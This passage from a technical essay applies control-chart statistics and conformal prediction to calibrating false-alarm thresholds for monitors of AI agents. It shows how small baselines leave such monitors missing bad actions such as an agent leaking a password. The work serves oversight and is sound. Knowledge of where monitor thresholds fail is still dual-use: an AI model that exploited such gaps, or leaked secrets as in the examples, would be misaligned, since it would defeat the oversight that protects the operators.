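The spread can be large even when the engineer has less to estimate. Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht, in *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̄ Control Chart*, took a chart with normal data and a known mean, so that only the standard deviation came from the baseline. They derived the exact distribution of the conditional false alarm rate and tabulated the value that it exceeds for only 5% of baselines. For three-sigma limits, with a nominal rate of 0.27%, and groups of five, their results include these:

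| Baseline groups of five | Rate exceeded for 5% of baselines | Multiple of the nominal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92% | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.47% | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.35% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.32% | 1.2 |

The textbook baseline of 20 groups therefore carries a one-in-twenty risk of more than tripling the false alarm rate. Jardim and colleagues also point out that underestimating the standard deviation raises the false alarm rate by more than an equally unlikely overestimate lowers it.

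A 2026 simulation appears to give a more comforting answer. Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, designed a CUSUM chart for production runs of 30 inspections. He drew 200 baselines at each of three sizes, set up the chart from each one and computed its in-control average run length, with a target of 30. These are the results for groups of five:

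| Baseline groups | Mean of the 200 ARLs | Middle 90% of ARLs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.2 | 24.9 to 31.0 |
| 50 | 29.4 | 26.4 to 30.9 |
| 100 | 29.7 | 27.6 to 30.8 |

Tran recommends at least 100 groups when the target has to hold firmly. The spread in ARL looks small mostly because the ARL cannot exceed 31. Production stops after 30 inspections, and a run without an alarm counts as 31. Good charts and overly lax ones therefore have similar ARLs. Small drops below the target, however, mean large increases in the risk of a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm were the same at every inspection, an ARL of 30 would mean a 6% chance of a false alarm during the production run, an ARL of 27.6 would mean 21%, and an ARL of 24.9 would mean 36%. This conversion is rough because a CUSUM starts at zero and its risk builds up over the first inspections, but it suggests that with 100 baseline groups,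 one chart in twenty has at least three times the intended risk.

The error grows when the baseline must also be used to estimate how several measurements depend on one another, as it might be for a monitor that combines several scores. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* fits a joint distribution to several sensors. In its simulations with 100 baseline observations and a target ARL of 200, the average ARL was 146 to 164 for two sensors and about 100 for three. The paper attributes the shortfall to estimation from the baseline, including the choice of model. The conditional ARLs of individual charts vary around these averages.

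### The same average in conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a popular machine learning method for setting such thresholds. It scores a held-out calibration sample with an already trained model and uses a percentile of the scores to decide which outcomes to treat as plausible for a new case. For a monitor with a permitted false alarm rate α, it sets the threshold at the r-th largest of m benign scores, where r is α(m + 1) rounded down. For α = 1% and m = 200, this is the second largest score, as in the example above.

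The method guarantees that a new benign case raises an alarm with probability at most α. The proof needs only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it lands among the top r with probability r/(m + 1), which is at most α. This probability is taken over the draw of both the calibration sample and the new case, so it is the average rate E[q]. The guarantee does not bound the q of any particular threshold.

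Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, drew this distinction. He calls the ordinary guarantee unconditional and defines a stronger property, training conditional validity, which requires that the sample drawn lead to an error rate above E with probability at most δ. He proved that split conformal prediction has this property automatically, but a small δ requires an E larger than the nominal rate. For continuous scores, his exact condition is the binomial sum given earlier. At a nominal 1% with 200 calibration scores and δ = 5%, it gives E = 2.35%, the same figure as the Beta distribution.

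He also gives a simpler formula, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the nominal rate. He calls it somewhat crude, and it is very loose at the low rates that monitors need. With δ = 5%, it gives 9.7% for 200 scores, where the exact value is 2.35%, and 3.7% for 2,000 scores, where the exact value is 1.39%. An engineer who used it to plan a baseline would ask for far too much data.

Cross-validation does not solve this problem. An engineer might repeatedly set a threshold on part of the data, count the false alarms on the rest, and average the results. Vovk notes, citing a standard statistics textbook, that cross-validation and the bootstrap estimate the unconditional error rate decently but the training-conditional rate poorly. Averaging over many splits largely removes the variation between thresholds that the engineer needs to know about.

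Later work treats the Beta distribution as the standard description of split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that coverage, the share of new cases handled correctly given one calibration sample, is at least as good as a Beta distribution predicts, even when scores tie. Ties are common when a language model grades suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10. If a monitor alarms only on scores strictly above the threshold, its false alarm rate is no worse than the Beta distribution implies. The rate is sometimes much lower, and the monitor then misses more of what it should detect. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the ordinary guarantee as controlling only the mean of this distribution. The lower tail determines how often an unlucky calibration sample leads to coverage well below the nominal level. A vendor that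 advertises a conformal 1% false alarm rate therefore promises only an average over calibration samples. If each of its customers calibrated on 200 independent cases, 40% of them would exceed 1%.

### Whether the average is enough

An organisation that runs many monitors may care mainly about the average false alarm rate. Suppose it has 50 monitors, each with its own baseline of 200 cases and each seeing 2,000 benign cases a day, and one team reviews all the alarms. The team can expect about 1,000 false alarms a day in total. Random variation in the baselines adds a standard deviation of only about 100, because the errors in the 50 thresholds largely cancel out. The unconditional rate is therefore the right number for planning the team's workload, and enlarging each baseline would improve the plan little.

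The argument is weaker if each monitor has its own reviewers. About 20 of the 50 monitors will have a rate above 1%, and four or five a rate above 2%, so some reviewers will receive twice the alarms they planned for while others receive almost none. Missed attacks don't cancel out either. If the shell-command monitor misses an agent leaking a password, an unusually low threshold on the customer-email monitor won't catch it.

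The cancellation also depends on the baselines being independent. A company might naturally collect one set of 200 harmless agent sessions and use it to set the threshold of every monitor. If that set happens to contain too few of the odd but harmless sessions that score highly, all the thresholds will tend to be too low. In the extreme case, where every monitor ranks the sessions in the same order, 50 monitors have the same relative spread as one, and the standard deviation of the total load is about 700 alarms a day instead of 100. With a correlation of one half between the monitors' false alarm rates, it is still about 500. Jiang and Yang describe a similar problem in factories, where the same Phase I estimates are used for both a control chart and a separate judgement of whether the process can meet its specifications, so one unlucky sample affects both decisions.

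The error from a small baseline persists even when the monitor handles heavy traffic. With a correct 1% threshold and 100,000 benign cases a day, chance alone moves the daily count of false alarms by about 30 in either direction. Sampling error in a 200-case baseline moves it by about 700, in the same direction every day for as long as the threshold is in place. Jardim and colleagues argue that a user most likely has a single reference sample, and that the chart's performance depends on the estimates from that sample. A company that keeps a threshold for six months relies on one baseline for that whole period. If it drew a fresh baseline every week, it would use 52 thresholds in a year, and its total false alarms would come close to the average.

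So the choice between the two kinds of performance depends on how many independent baselines contribute to the outcome the operator cares about. If there are many, the average describes that outcome well. With one or two, the operator needs to know how bad the outcome could be if a baseline is unlucky.

A busy operator will notice some of the errors. If a monitor that should raise 1,000 alarms a day raises 2,350 on its first day, somebody will investigate, though the cause could also be an attack or a change in the traffic. A threshold that is too high is harder to notice because it only reduces the number of alarms.

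Whether a chart is designed for good average performance or good conditional performance affects how well it works in practice. *Design of variance control charts with estimated parameters* (2022) tested each kind of chart by the other's standard and found major differences. Knoth, who prefers to work with the unconditional distribution of run lengths, objects that guaranteeing a minimum conditional ARL to protect against an unlucky baseline makes a chart substantially slower on average to detect a real change.

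## Thresholds that keep a false alarm limit with stated confidence

An operator who relies on a single baseline can guard against an unlucky one by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more bad actions. How far to raise it depends on the assurance the operator wants. In the early 2000s, Albers and Kallenberg, of the University of Twente, developed two criteria for control charts, which lead to quite different thresholds.

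### Right on average, or within the limit

The bias criterion requires the right performance on average over all the baselines that the operator might have drawn. For a false alarm limit α, it sets E[q] = α, where q is again the conditional false alarm rate. The exceedance probability criterion applies to the one threshold in use and requires

P(q > α) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small probability such as 5% or 10%. Albers and Kallenberg (2004), in *Self adapting control charts*, investigated both, along with a criterion based on semi-variance, which counts errors in one direction only. Does and colleagues consider the exceedance criterion much more useful.

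The exceedance criterion also removes the conflict between false alarm rates and run lengths. For independent cases, a false alarm rate of q gives a conditional ARL of 1/q, so the rate is at most 1% exactly when the ARL is at least 100, and both conditions have the same probability.

Suppose an operator fits a normal distribution to 30 benign scores, wants a 1% limit, and sets the threshold at the sample mean plus k sample standard deviations. If the scores really are normal, the two criteria give these results:

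| Choice of k | k | Average false alarm rate | Chance of a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.33 | 1.5% | About half |
| Bias criterion | 2.50 | 1.0% | About a third |
| Exceedance criterion, δ = 5% | 3.06 | 0.27% | 5% |

The last multiplier comes from standard tables of tolerance limits. An upper tolerance limit is a value, computed from a sample, that exceeds at least a stated share of the population with a stated confidence. Here the share is 99% and the confidence is 95%. Does and colleagues point out that for charts of single observations, the exceedance criterion gives exactly this kind of limit, so engineers can use the tolerance formulas that already exist for many distributions.

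### The counting rule

A tolerance limit can also be set from the ranking of the scores alone, without assuming anything about their distribution. The theory goes back to Samuel Wilks in the 1940s and relies on the same Beta distribution of q as before. The procedure for an AI monitor is as follows.

1. Fix the limit α and the risk δ before looking at the scores.
2. Score m independent benign cases and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
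3. For r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute the chance that the r-th largest score gives a false alarm rate above α:

   P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1.

4. Find the largest r for which this chance is at most δ. Use the r-th largest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm only on scores above it.
5. If the chance exceeds δ even at r = 1, set no threshold. The baseline is too small for that limit at that confidence.

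With δ = 5%, step 4 is the same as choosing the largest r whose upper 95% Beta bound is within the limit. Any smaller r also meets the requirement, but it gives a higher threshold, so the monitor catches fewer bad actions.

For example, a company has scores for 1,000 benign actions and wants at most a 5% chance (δ) that its false alarm rate exceeds 1%. If it sets the threshold at the r-th largest score, that chance is 1.0% at r = 4, 2.9% at r = 5 and 6.6% at r = 6, so it uses the fifth largest score. The tenth largest would give an average false alarm rate of about 1%, but a 46% chance of exceeding the limit.

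The next table applies the rule to other baseline sizes. The last column gives the detection rate of a threshold whose false alarm rate equals the average in the third column. As before, this assumes that benign scores are normal and that bad actions score three standard deviations higher on average.

| Baseline scores | Rank r | Average false alarm rate | Bad actions caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
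| 200 | None | – | – |
| 299 | 1 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 500 | 2 | 0.40% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 13 | 0.65% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 84 | 0.84% | 73% |
| Known distribution | – | 1.00% | 75% |

More baseline data therefore improves detection here, because the safety margin shrinks as the sample grows and the threshold can come down towards the true 1% point.

The rank moves in whole steps, which makes the rule stricter than necessary at some sample sizes. With 472 scores and a 1% limit, only the largest score qualifies as the threshold, and its chance of breaking the limit is 0.9%, far below the 5% that the operator would accept. With 473 scores, the second largest also qualifies, and using it doubles the average false alarm rate from 0.21% to 0.42%. The main drawbacks of such limits, according to Does and colleagues, are this discreteness and the large samples required. They refer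 to a method by Young and Mathew that interpolates between neighbouring scores to bring the confidence closer to the intended value. The method can also extrapolate beyond the largest score when the sample is too small, but then the threshold depends on a guess about unobserved scores.

### How many benign cases a limit needs

The smallest usable baseline is the one for which r = 1 just qualifies. The largest of m scores has a false alarm rate above α only if all m benign cases fell outside the top α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

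m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction in the last step because log(1 − α) is negative. The minimum samples are:

| False alarm limit | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.05% | 4,605 | 5,990 | 9,209 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more benign cases, while dividing the false alarm limit by ten takes ten times as many. The operator with 50 reviews a day, whose limit is 0.05%, needs almost 6,000 benign cases before any threshold qualifies at 95% confidence.

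Engineers in other fields use the same formula. *Sample size by Wilks formula*, by Lemaitre and Iooss, documents an R function that computes it and cites work on nuclear plant safety. The function's default settings give the 59 in the table, and its "order" argument sets the rank. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives a version for mental arithmetic, in which 1/α tests without a failure give 63% confidence, 2/α give 86% and 3/α give 95%. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, this shortcut gives 300 cases, and the exact answer is 299.

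That article is about a slightly different task that is also useful for monitors, in which a company checks a threshold already chosen from other data on fresh benign cases. The company can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 1% if 299 fresh cases raise no alarm, if 473 raise at most one, or if 628 raise at most two. A small test rejects many acceptable thresholds. A threshold with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 cases without an alarm only 22% of the time.

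A company with only 200 benign scores can't certify a 1% false alarm limit at 95% confidence unless it collects 99 more benign scores or assumes a shape for the tail of the distribution. With its largest score as the threshold, it can claim a limit of 1.5% with 95% confidence, or 1% with 87% confidence. With 23 benign units, the number available in one audit of agent monitors, the lowest limit at 95% confidence is 12.2%.

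The confidence applies to each threshold separately. A company that sets thresholds for 50 monitors from 50 independent baselines, each at 95% confidence, may have two or three that exceed their false alarm limits, and the chance that at least one does could be as high as 92%. To be 95% sure that all 50 stay within their limits, it can divide δ by 50. The minimum baseline for a 1% limit then rises from 299 cases to 688 per monitor. Redrawing a baseline because the first threshold looked too high also weakens the guarantee, because it favours baselines that give low thresholds.

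### Looser bounds, and bounds for every threshold at once

Some papers derive the same kind of guarantee from a general inequality instead of the exact Beta distribution, which can take far more data. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built a detector that learns only from safe examples and flags language-model activations that are unlike them. As a possible procedure for deployment, they set the threshold at the empirical (1 − α) quantile of m separate safe scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false alarm rate is at most

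α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With 1,000 scores, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the DKW bound on the false alarm rate is 5.3%, while the exact 95% bound for a threshold at the tenth largest score is 1.57%. To keep the rate within 1%, an operator would need more than 18,400 safe cases with the DKW bound and 299 with the counting rule. For a 0.1% limit, the operator would need more than 1.8 million with the DKW bound and 2,995 with the counting rule.

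The DKW bound is so loose because it adds the same allowance at every point of the score distribution. The allowance has to cover the middle, where the sampling error of a proportion is about five times as large as at the 99th percentile. The allowance matters less with a lot of data and a lenient limit. With 200,000 calibration scores, it falls to 0.3 percentage points, which is small beside a 5% limit but three times the size of a 0.1% limit. Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples per model and measured detection at a 5% false alarm rate, though they didn't use the procedure in their experiments.

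In exchange, the DKW bound holds for all thresholds simultaneously. The counting rule holds only for one limit fixed in advance, so an operator who compares several thresholds on the same baseline and then picks one can't claim 95% confidence for it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that also holds for all thresholds simultaneously but is much tighter in the tail, where monitors operate.

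They work with conformal p-values. In the terms used here, the p-value of a new case with score s is

(1 + the number of baseline scores that are at least s) / (m + 1).

A small p-value means that few benign cases in the baseline looked as suspicious as the case being scored. The split conformal rule raises an alarm when the p-value is at most α. Bates and colleagues call these p-values marginally valid because their guarantee holds on average over baselines. They then construct calibration-conditional p-values, which have a guarantee for the particular baseline drawn. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the baseline, the chance that a benign case gets a calibration-conditional p-value of t or less is at most t, for all t simultaneously.

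The construction uses an increasing list of bounds b₁, b₂, …, bₘ, chosen so that the sorted values of m uniform random numbers all stay below their respective bounds with probability at least 1 − δ. A case whose ordinary p-value is i/(m + 1) gets bᵢ instead. One such list, based on the Simes inequality, is designed to be tight for small i. With 1,000 baseline cases and δ = 10%, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, whereas the DKW formula raises it to about 0.040. The counting rule, which covers only one limit, gives 0.0023, so being able to choose the threshold afterwards roughly doubles the p-value in the extreme tail. Less far into the tail, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, compared with 0.031 for a single limit fixed in advance.

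Bates and colleagues also show that a monitor can exceed its nominal false alarm rate when it pools many cases and relies on marginal p-values. Fisher's method combines the p-values of a batch into one test of whether anything in it is abnormal. If the batch is three times as large as the baseline and entirely benign, a test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm 20.5% of the time in large samples. For the worst tenth of baselines, the rate is at least 71.7%. This happens because every p-value in the batch depends on the same baseline, so errors in the baseline shift the p-values in the same direction and add up when the test combines them.

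### Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap

The counting rule works for a monitor that judges each case separately. A CUSUM or EWMA chart accumulates scores, so the rank of any single score doesn't determine the chart's false alarm behaviour. In *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) show how to apply the exceedance criterion to almost any chart.

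Their main illustration is a CUSUM for normal observations with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, designed to detect a rise of 1. The chart plots

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − μ̂ − ½), with S₀ = 0,

where μ̂ is the average of n baseline observations. With the true mean in place of μ̂, a threshold of 2.84 gives an in-control ARL of 100. Gandy and Kvaløy show that the actual ARL varies widely with the baseline, even with 1,000 observations. A small error in μ̂ matters because the chart adds it at every step.

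The table below illustrates the sizes involved, using Siegmund's approximation for the ARL of a CUSUM. Does and colleagues describe this approximation as very accurate for charts aimed at small and moderate shifts. The last column shows the mean time to detect a rise of 1 when μ̂ is correct.

| Baseline observations | Middle 95% of ARLs at threshold 2.84 | Threshold for an ARL of at least 100 with 90% confidence | Mean time to detection at that threshold |
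|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 to 413 | 3.85 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 43 to 266 | 3.50 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 75 to 134 | 3.03 | 6.4 |
| Known mean | 100 | 2.84 | 6.0 |

Gandy and Kvaløy also tried the bias criterion on this chart, setting the threshold so that the unconditional ARL was 100. The threshold barely changed, and short ARLs became slightly more common.

For most charts no formula gives the adjusted threshold, so they estimate it by bootstrapping. A bootstrap treats the estimated distribution as the truth, draws many artificial baselines from it, and observes how far the usual procedure goes wrong. Write P for the true in-control distribution, P̂ for its estimate, and ξ̂ for the estimated parameters that the chart uses, such as μ̂. Let c(P; ξ̂) be the threshold that would give the target ARL if the data came from P and the chart ran with ξ̂. The operator needs this threshold but can't compute it,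 because P is unknown. For 90% confidence, the algorithm is:

1. From the n baseline observations, estimate P̂ and ξ̂, and compute the ordinary threshold c(P̂; ξ̂).
2. Draw an artificial baseline of n observations from P̂, and estimate P̂* and ξ̂* from it as if it were real data.
3. Compute the error c(P̂*; ξ̂*) − c(P̂; ξ̂*). The first term is the threshold that an engineer with this artificial baseline would choose. The second is the threshold that the engineer would actually need, since here P̂ is the true distribution.
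4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Gandy and Kvaløy use 1,000 repetitions.
5. Find the 10th percentile of the errors. It is normally negative, because an unlucky baseline gives too low a threshold.
6. Subtract this percentile from the ordinary threshold, which raises it.

The same steps work if the target is the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period instead of an ARL. The method is approximate, and it is more accurate if errors are measured as differences between the logarithms of thresholds. In simulations with normal data, 50 baseline observations and a 90% target, the adjusted threshold was high enough 88.1% of the time without logarithms and 89.6% with them. The bootstrap in these simulations was parametric, meaning it drew the artificial baselines from a fitted normal distribution.

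*spcadjust*, which describes Gandy and Kvaløy's R package for the method, gives one example. From 100 observations, they estimate a mean of −0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.921, when the true values are 0 and 1. For an ARL of 500, the ordinary threshold is 4.1 and the adjusted threshold, at 90% confidence, is 5.5. In a run where the mean rose after 80 observations, the ordinary threshold gave two false alarms before the change, and the adjusted threshold detected the change only slightly later.

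The alternative is a nonparametric bootstrap, which draws the artificial baselines from the observed scores, with replacement. Gandy and Kvaløy mainly recommend the parametric kind for Shewhart charts, because these charts depend heavily on the tail of the distribution. A resampled baseline can never contain a score above the largest observed, so if the threshold belongs near or beyond that score, resampling gives almost no information about how far off the threshold could be. For a Shewhart chart of normal data, the parametric bootstrap is exact, given enough repetitions. With the 30 benign scores from the earlier example and 95% confidence, it reproduces the tolerance multiplier of 3.06.

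A parametric bootstrap corrects for a small sample but not for a wrong model. In Gandy and Kvaløy's test, a CUSUM chart missed its guarantee when the data were exponential but the parametric bootstrap assumed a normal distribution. The nonparametric bootstrap did well, especially with 500 baseline observations. Suspicion scores are often skewed, so an operator who flags single cases and has enough data is better off with the counting rule, which needs neither a model nor a simulation. The bootstrap is more useful for a CUSUM or EWMA of the scores. Its result changes a little from run to run, so Does and colleagues suggest averaging about 100 runs, or using published tables of adjusted limits if the data are normal.

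### What the guarantee costs

Does and colleagues strongly encourage engineers to use the exceedance criterion and call its effects on detection "minimal", though they say an adjusted CUSUM is a little slower. Gandy and Kvaløy also found only a slight increase in the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Albers and Kallenberg (2000), in *Estimation in Shewhart control charts*, argued that corrected charts remain powerful enough at moderate sample sizes to reduce the advised baseline from 300 observations to 40. A baseline that small is enough only if one assumes the shape of the distribution, because by the counting rule 40 scores can't support any limit below 7.2% at 95% confidence.

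Knoth considers the guarantee too conservative because it slows detection. He also objects that the calculations for CUSUM and EWMA charts are slow and complicated, and that it is hard to explain to a practitioner what a probability means for an ARL that is itself random. He proposes limiting the unconditional chance of a false alarm within a planned period instead, which requires a smaller adjustment.

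Even that smaller adjustment can greatly delay detection of small changes. For a two-sided EWMA chart of a process variance, with λ = 0.1 and a baseline of 50 groups of five, Knoth's method increases the average time to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation from 49 samples to 173. For a 50% rise, the average time increases only from 9.0 to 11.5 samples. He reports that guaranteeing a minimum ARL delays detection substantially more, and he advises a larger baseline for detecting small changes.

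The two sides disagree partly because they studied different problems. Does and colleagues reviewed charts for a mean, and Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations used a shift of one standard deviation, which a CUSUM detects within about ten points even after the adjustment. Among Knoth's cases, the adjustment delays detection most for small changes in a variance estimated from little data. A change that is small relative to the baseline's uncertainty is hard to distinguish from an error in the baseline, so a method that protects against such errors also delays the alarm.

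For a monitor that judges single actions, the guarantee causes more missed detections instead of longer delays. In the earlier table, the guarantee with 299 baseline scores lowers the detection rate from 75% to 61%. If an agent misbehaves repeatedly and the monitor has an independent chance of catching each action, the average number of bad actions up to the first catch rises only from 1.3 to 1.6. But when an agent's only bad action is leaking one password, the company misses 14 more leaks in every hundred. The effect also depends on how well the scores separate good actions from bad. With a gap of five standard deviations, the detection rate falls only from 99.6% to 98.9%.

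These figures are for a typical baseline. With only 299 scores, the threshold is the largest score, and one baseline in twenty gives a false alarm rate below 0.02%. In those cases, with a gap of three standard deviations, the monitor catches at most 28% of bad actions. The exceedance criterion protects only against too many false alarms, so the operator should also check the detection rate on known attacks before accepting the threshold.

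A small relaxation of the limit can recover most of the lost detection. Consider an operator with 1,000 baseline scores who aims for a false alarm rate of about 1% but can tolerate 1.5%. With a 1.5% limit at 95% confidence, the operator can set the threshold at the ninth largest score, which gives an average false alarm rate of 0.90% and a detection rate of about 74%. A strict 1% limit requires the fifth largest score, which gives a detection rate of about 66%. The choice depends on whether the 1% is a hard limit, such as a term in a contract, or a planning figure.

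### Which criterion suits which operator

The exceedance criterion suits an operator who will use one threshold for a long time and has promised to keep its false alarm rate within a limit. When one review team handles alarms from many monitors with independent baselines, the bias criterion gives the right total workload and lowers detection less.

Knoth's criterion is better for an alarm whose first occurrence is the costly event, over a period that the operator can state in advance. Suppose a company plans a trial of 30 agent runs, will stop the whole trial at the first alarm, and accepts a 5% chance of stopping it needlessly. It sets the threshold at the largest score among m earlier benign runs. If the runs are independent and alike, the highest of all m + 30 scores is equally likely to belong to any run. The chance of a false alarm during the trial is therefore

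30 / (m + 30),

which is 5% when m = 570. This figure includes both the luck of the baseline and the luck of the trial.

The exceedance criterion would require far more data for the same trial. The company would need 1,753 benign runs to be 95% confident that the threshold it uses has at most a 5% chance of needlessly stopping the trial. Its overall chance of a needless stop would then be only 1.7%, which is more protection than it asked for in a single trial.

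With 570 runs, about 38% of possible baselines give a threshold whose own risk is above 5%. This doesn't matter for one trial, because the company faces only the combined risk of 5%. If it reuses the threshold in later trials, an unlucky baseline raises the risk in every one, so the company again needs a guarantee about the specific threshold it has.

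## Counting the tail or fitting a curve to it

A company whose baseline is too small for the counting rule might fit a curve to its scores and read the threshold off the curve, which can extend past the largest score. The fit uses every score instead of only the top few. But it assumes the curve has the right shape far out in the tail, where the baseline has few or no scores to check it against.

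### Model error and stochastic error

*Nonparametric control of the conditional performance in statistical process monitoring* (Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does, 2020) follows Albers, Kallenberg and Nurdiati in dividing the error of an estimated limit into model error, which comes from assuming the wrong kind of distribution, and stochastic error, which comes from estimating with a finite sample. A larger baseline reduces the stochastic error but not the model error. Counting has no model error, but its stochastic error is usually larger than a fitted curve's.

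Both errors grow as the false alarm limit falls. The stochastic error grows because fewer baseline scores lie in the tail.

To see the model error alone, suppose that benign scores are lognormal, a skewed distribution in which the logarithm of the score is normal (here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The company knows the mean and standard deviation of the scores exactly but wrongly assumes a normal curve:

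| Intended false alarm rate | Threshold from the normal curve | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.20 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 6.68 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 8.33 | 1.7% |
| 0.05% | 8.76 | 1.5% |

At a target false alarm rate of 5%, the wrong curve happens to give the right threshold, so a check at that level would miss the error. At a target of 0.05%, the actual rate is 30 times the target, and the team that can review 50 alarms a day receives 1,500 false alarms a day.

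Albers and Kallenberg (2004), in *Empirical Non-Parametric Control Charts*, call counting the ideal solution in principle, but say that without a correction its stochastic error can make a chart unstable enough that this seems to outweigh the benefit. They propose corrected limits that make counting feasible with much smaller samples, though these are still larger than engineers usually collect, and the correction somewhat reduces detection.

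### Charts that assume a normal distribution

Averages of many measurements tend towards a normal distribution, so an engineer might chart averages to try to avoid model error. Huberts, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2018) tested this by simulation in *The performance of X̄ control charts for large non-normally distributed datasets*. In one case, each plotted point was the average of 30 lognormal values, and the limits included a correction for estimation that would give an expected ARL of 1,000 if the averages were normal.

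| Averages in the baseline | Mean ARL | Middle 90% of ARLs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 121 | 25 to 315 |
| 50 | 127 | 38 to 293 |
| 100 | 124 | 54 to 244 |
| 200 | 128 | 70 to 212 |

More data narrows the spread of ARLs, but around a value one eighth of the target. When each point was the average of five uniform values, the ARLs were too long instead. Nearly half of the baselines of 30 averages gave limits that no in-control point could cross.

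Chen, Goldsman and colleagues (2014) prove in *Symmetric X Charts* that if the data have a bounded range and the engineer estimates the standard deviation, then limits at k estimated standard deviations from the known mean have an infinite in-control ARL for any k above 1, however large the baseline. Let D be the distance from the mean to the farther end of the range. The estimated standard deviation can be as high as D, and whenever it is at least D/k, the limits enclose the whole range and the chart never raises a false alarm. Some baselines produce such an estimate, and even a tiny chance of an infinite wait for a false alarm makes the average wait infinite. With a large baseline this chance is often negligible, so the result is mainly another reason to distrust the average ARL, which they call flawed.

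The paper also shows that the two errors can offset each other. For symmetric data with much heavier tails than the normal distribution (a kurtosis of 10 instead of 3), three-sigma limits give an ARL of 68.5 instead of 370 when the standard deviation is known. Estimating the standard deviation from 20 observations raises the ARL to 113, which is closer to the target, but only because a few very long waits pull up the average.

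When an AI monitor's scores bunch near 0 and 1, limits that enclose the whole range need not be rare. In an extreme example, every benign case scores exactly 0 or 1, and the threshold is set 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for a nominal 1% false alarm rate. If 10% of benign cases score 1, the threshold is 0.80 and the actual false alarm rate is 10%. If 16% score 1, the threshold is 1.01, above the highest possible score, so the monitor can't raise an alarm even for an attack.

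### Counted limits against transformations and the bootstrap

Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does built control limits from ranked observations, using Young and Mathew's interpolation. Their charts have both a lower and an upper limit. Without extrapolation, the widest possible limits are the smallest and largest observations. Even with these limits, it takes 473 observations to be 95% confident that the total false alarm rate is at most 1%, and 1,756 for the conventional 0.27%. A monitor with only an upper threshold needs fewer, 299 and 1,109 respectively.

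Their practical example uses 1,632 torque measurements from bolts in truck engines, with a 0.27% limit at 90% confidence. The range from the smallest to the largest measurement gives 93.4% confidence, which is more than necessary, and dropping the smallest gives 81.6%, which is too little. Interpolating between the two smallest measurements, 161.71 and 161.74, with a weight of 0.71 on the smallest, gives a lower limit of 161.719. A plot of the tails showed that the data weren't normal, although they looked normal in a histogram. Three-sigma limits would have been narrower on both sides.

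Goedhart and colleagues then tested the method on normal, lognormal, chi-square and Student's t data, the last two with four degrees of freedom, using baselines of 100 to 2,500 observations. They compared it with three alternatives: tolerance limits for normal data, the same limits after a transformation intended to make the data normal, and Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap with a flexible family of curves, the Pearson system. For a 0.27% limit at 90% confidence, a method should exceed the limit for 10% of baselines. With 2,500 observations, the results were:

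| Data | Normal limits | Transformation | Bootstrap | Ranked observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.6% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 10.3% |
| Chi-square | 100% | 25.9% | 46.5% | 9.9% |
| Lognormal | 99.9% | 32.7% | 100% | 9.4% |
| Student's t | 100% | 73.6% | 29.9% | 10.0% |

The transformation did worse on the t data as the baseline grew, failing for 39.5% of baselines with 250 observations and 73.6% with 2,500. Random error makes some of the limits wide enough when the baseline is small, but with more data nearly all of them fall close to the same wrong value.

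Extrapolation beyond the largest observation was unreliable. With 250 or 500 observations, the limits failed for 19% to 27% of baselines. With 100, they failed for 8% to 12% but were often too far out to detect much. On normal data they caught a shift of two standard deviations at 2.4% of points on average, compared with 10.1% for the normal limits. The paper advises accepting a looser limit or lower confidence instead of extrapolating.

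Counting also detects a shift less often when the normal curve is correct. With 2,500 normal observations, the same shift triggered an alarm at 11.6% of points under ranked limits and 14.6% under normal limits.

### Scores with ties

Suppose a language model judge scores suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and 3% of benign cases score 8 or more and 0.4% score 9 or more. No cut-off then gives a 1% false alarm rate. At 100,000 benign cases a day, a cut-off of 8 gives 3,000 false alarms a day and a cut-off of 9 gives 400.

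In a baseline of 1,000 cases with these proportions, 30 score at least 8 and 4 score at least 9, so the tenth largest score is 8. If the monitor raises an alarm on scores strictly above 8, its alarm rate is 0.4%. If a programmer writes "at least 8" instead, the rate is 3% and the counting rule's guarantee no longer holds.

To reach exactly 1%, the monitor can flag every case that scores 9 or more and a random share w of those that score 8:

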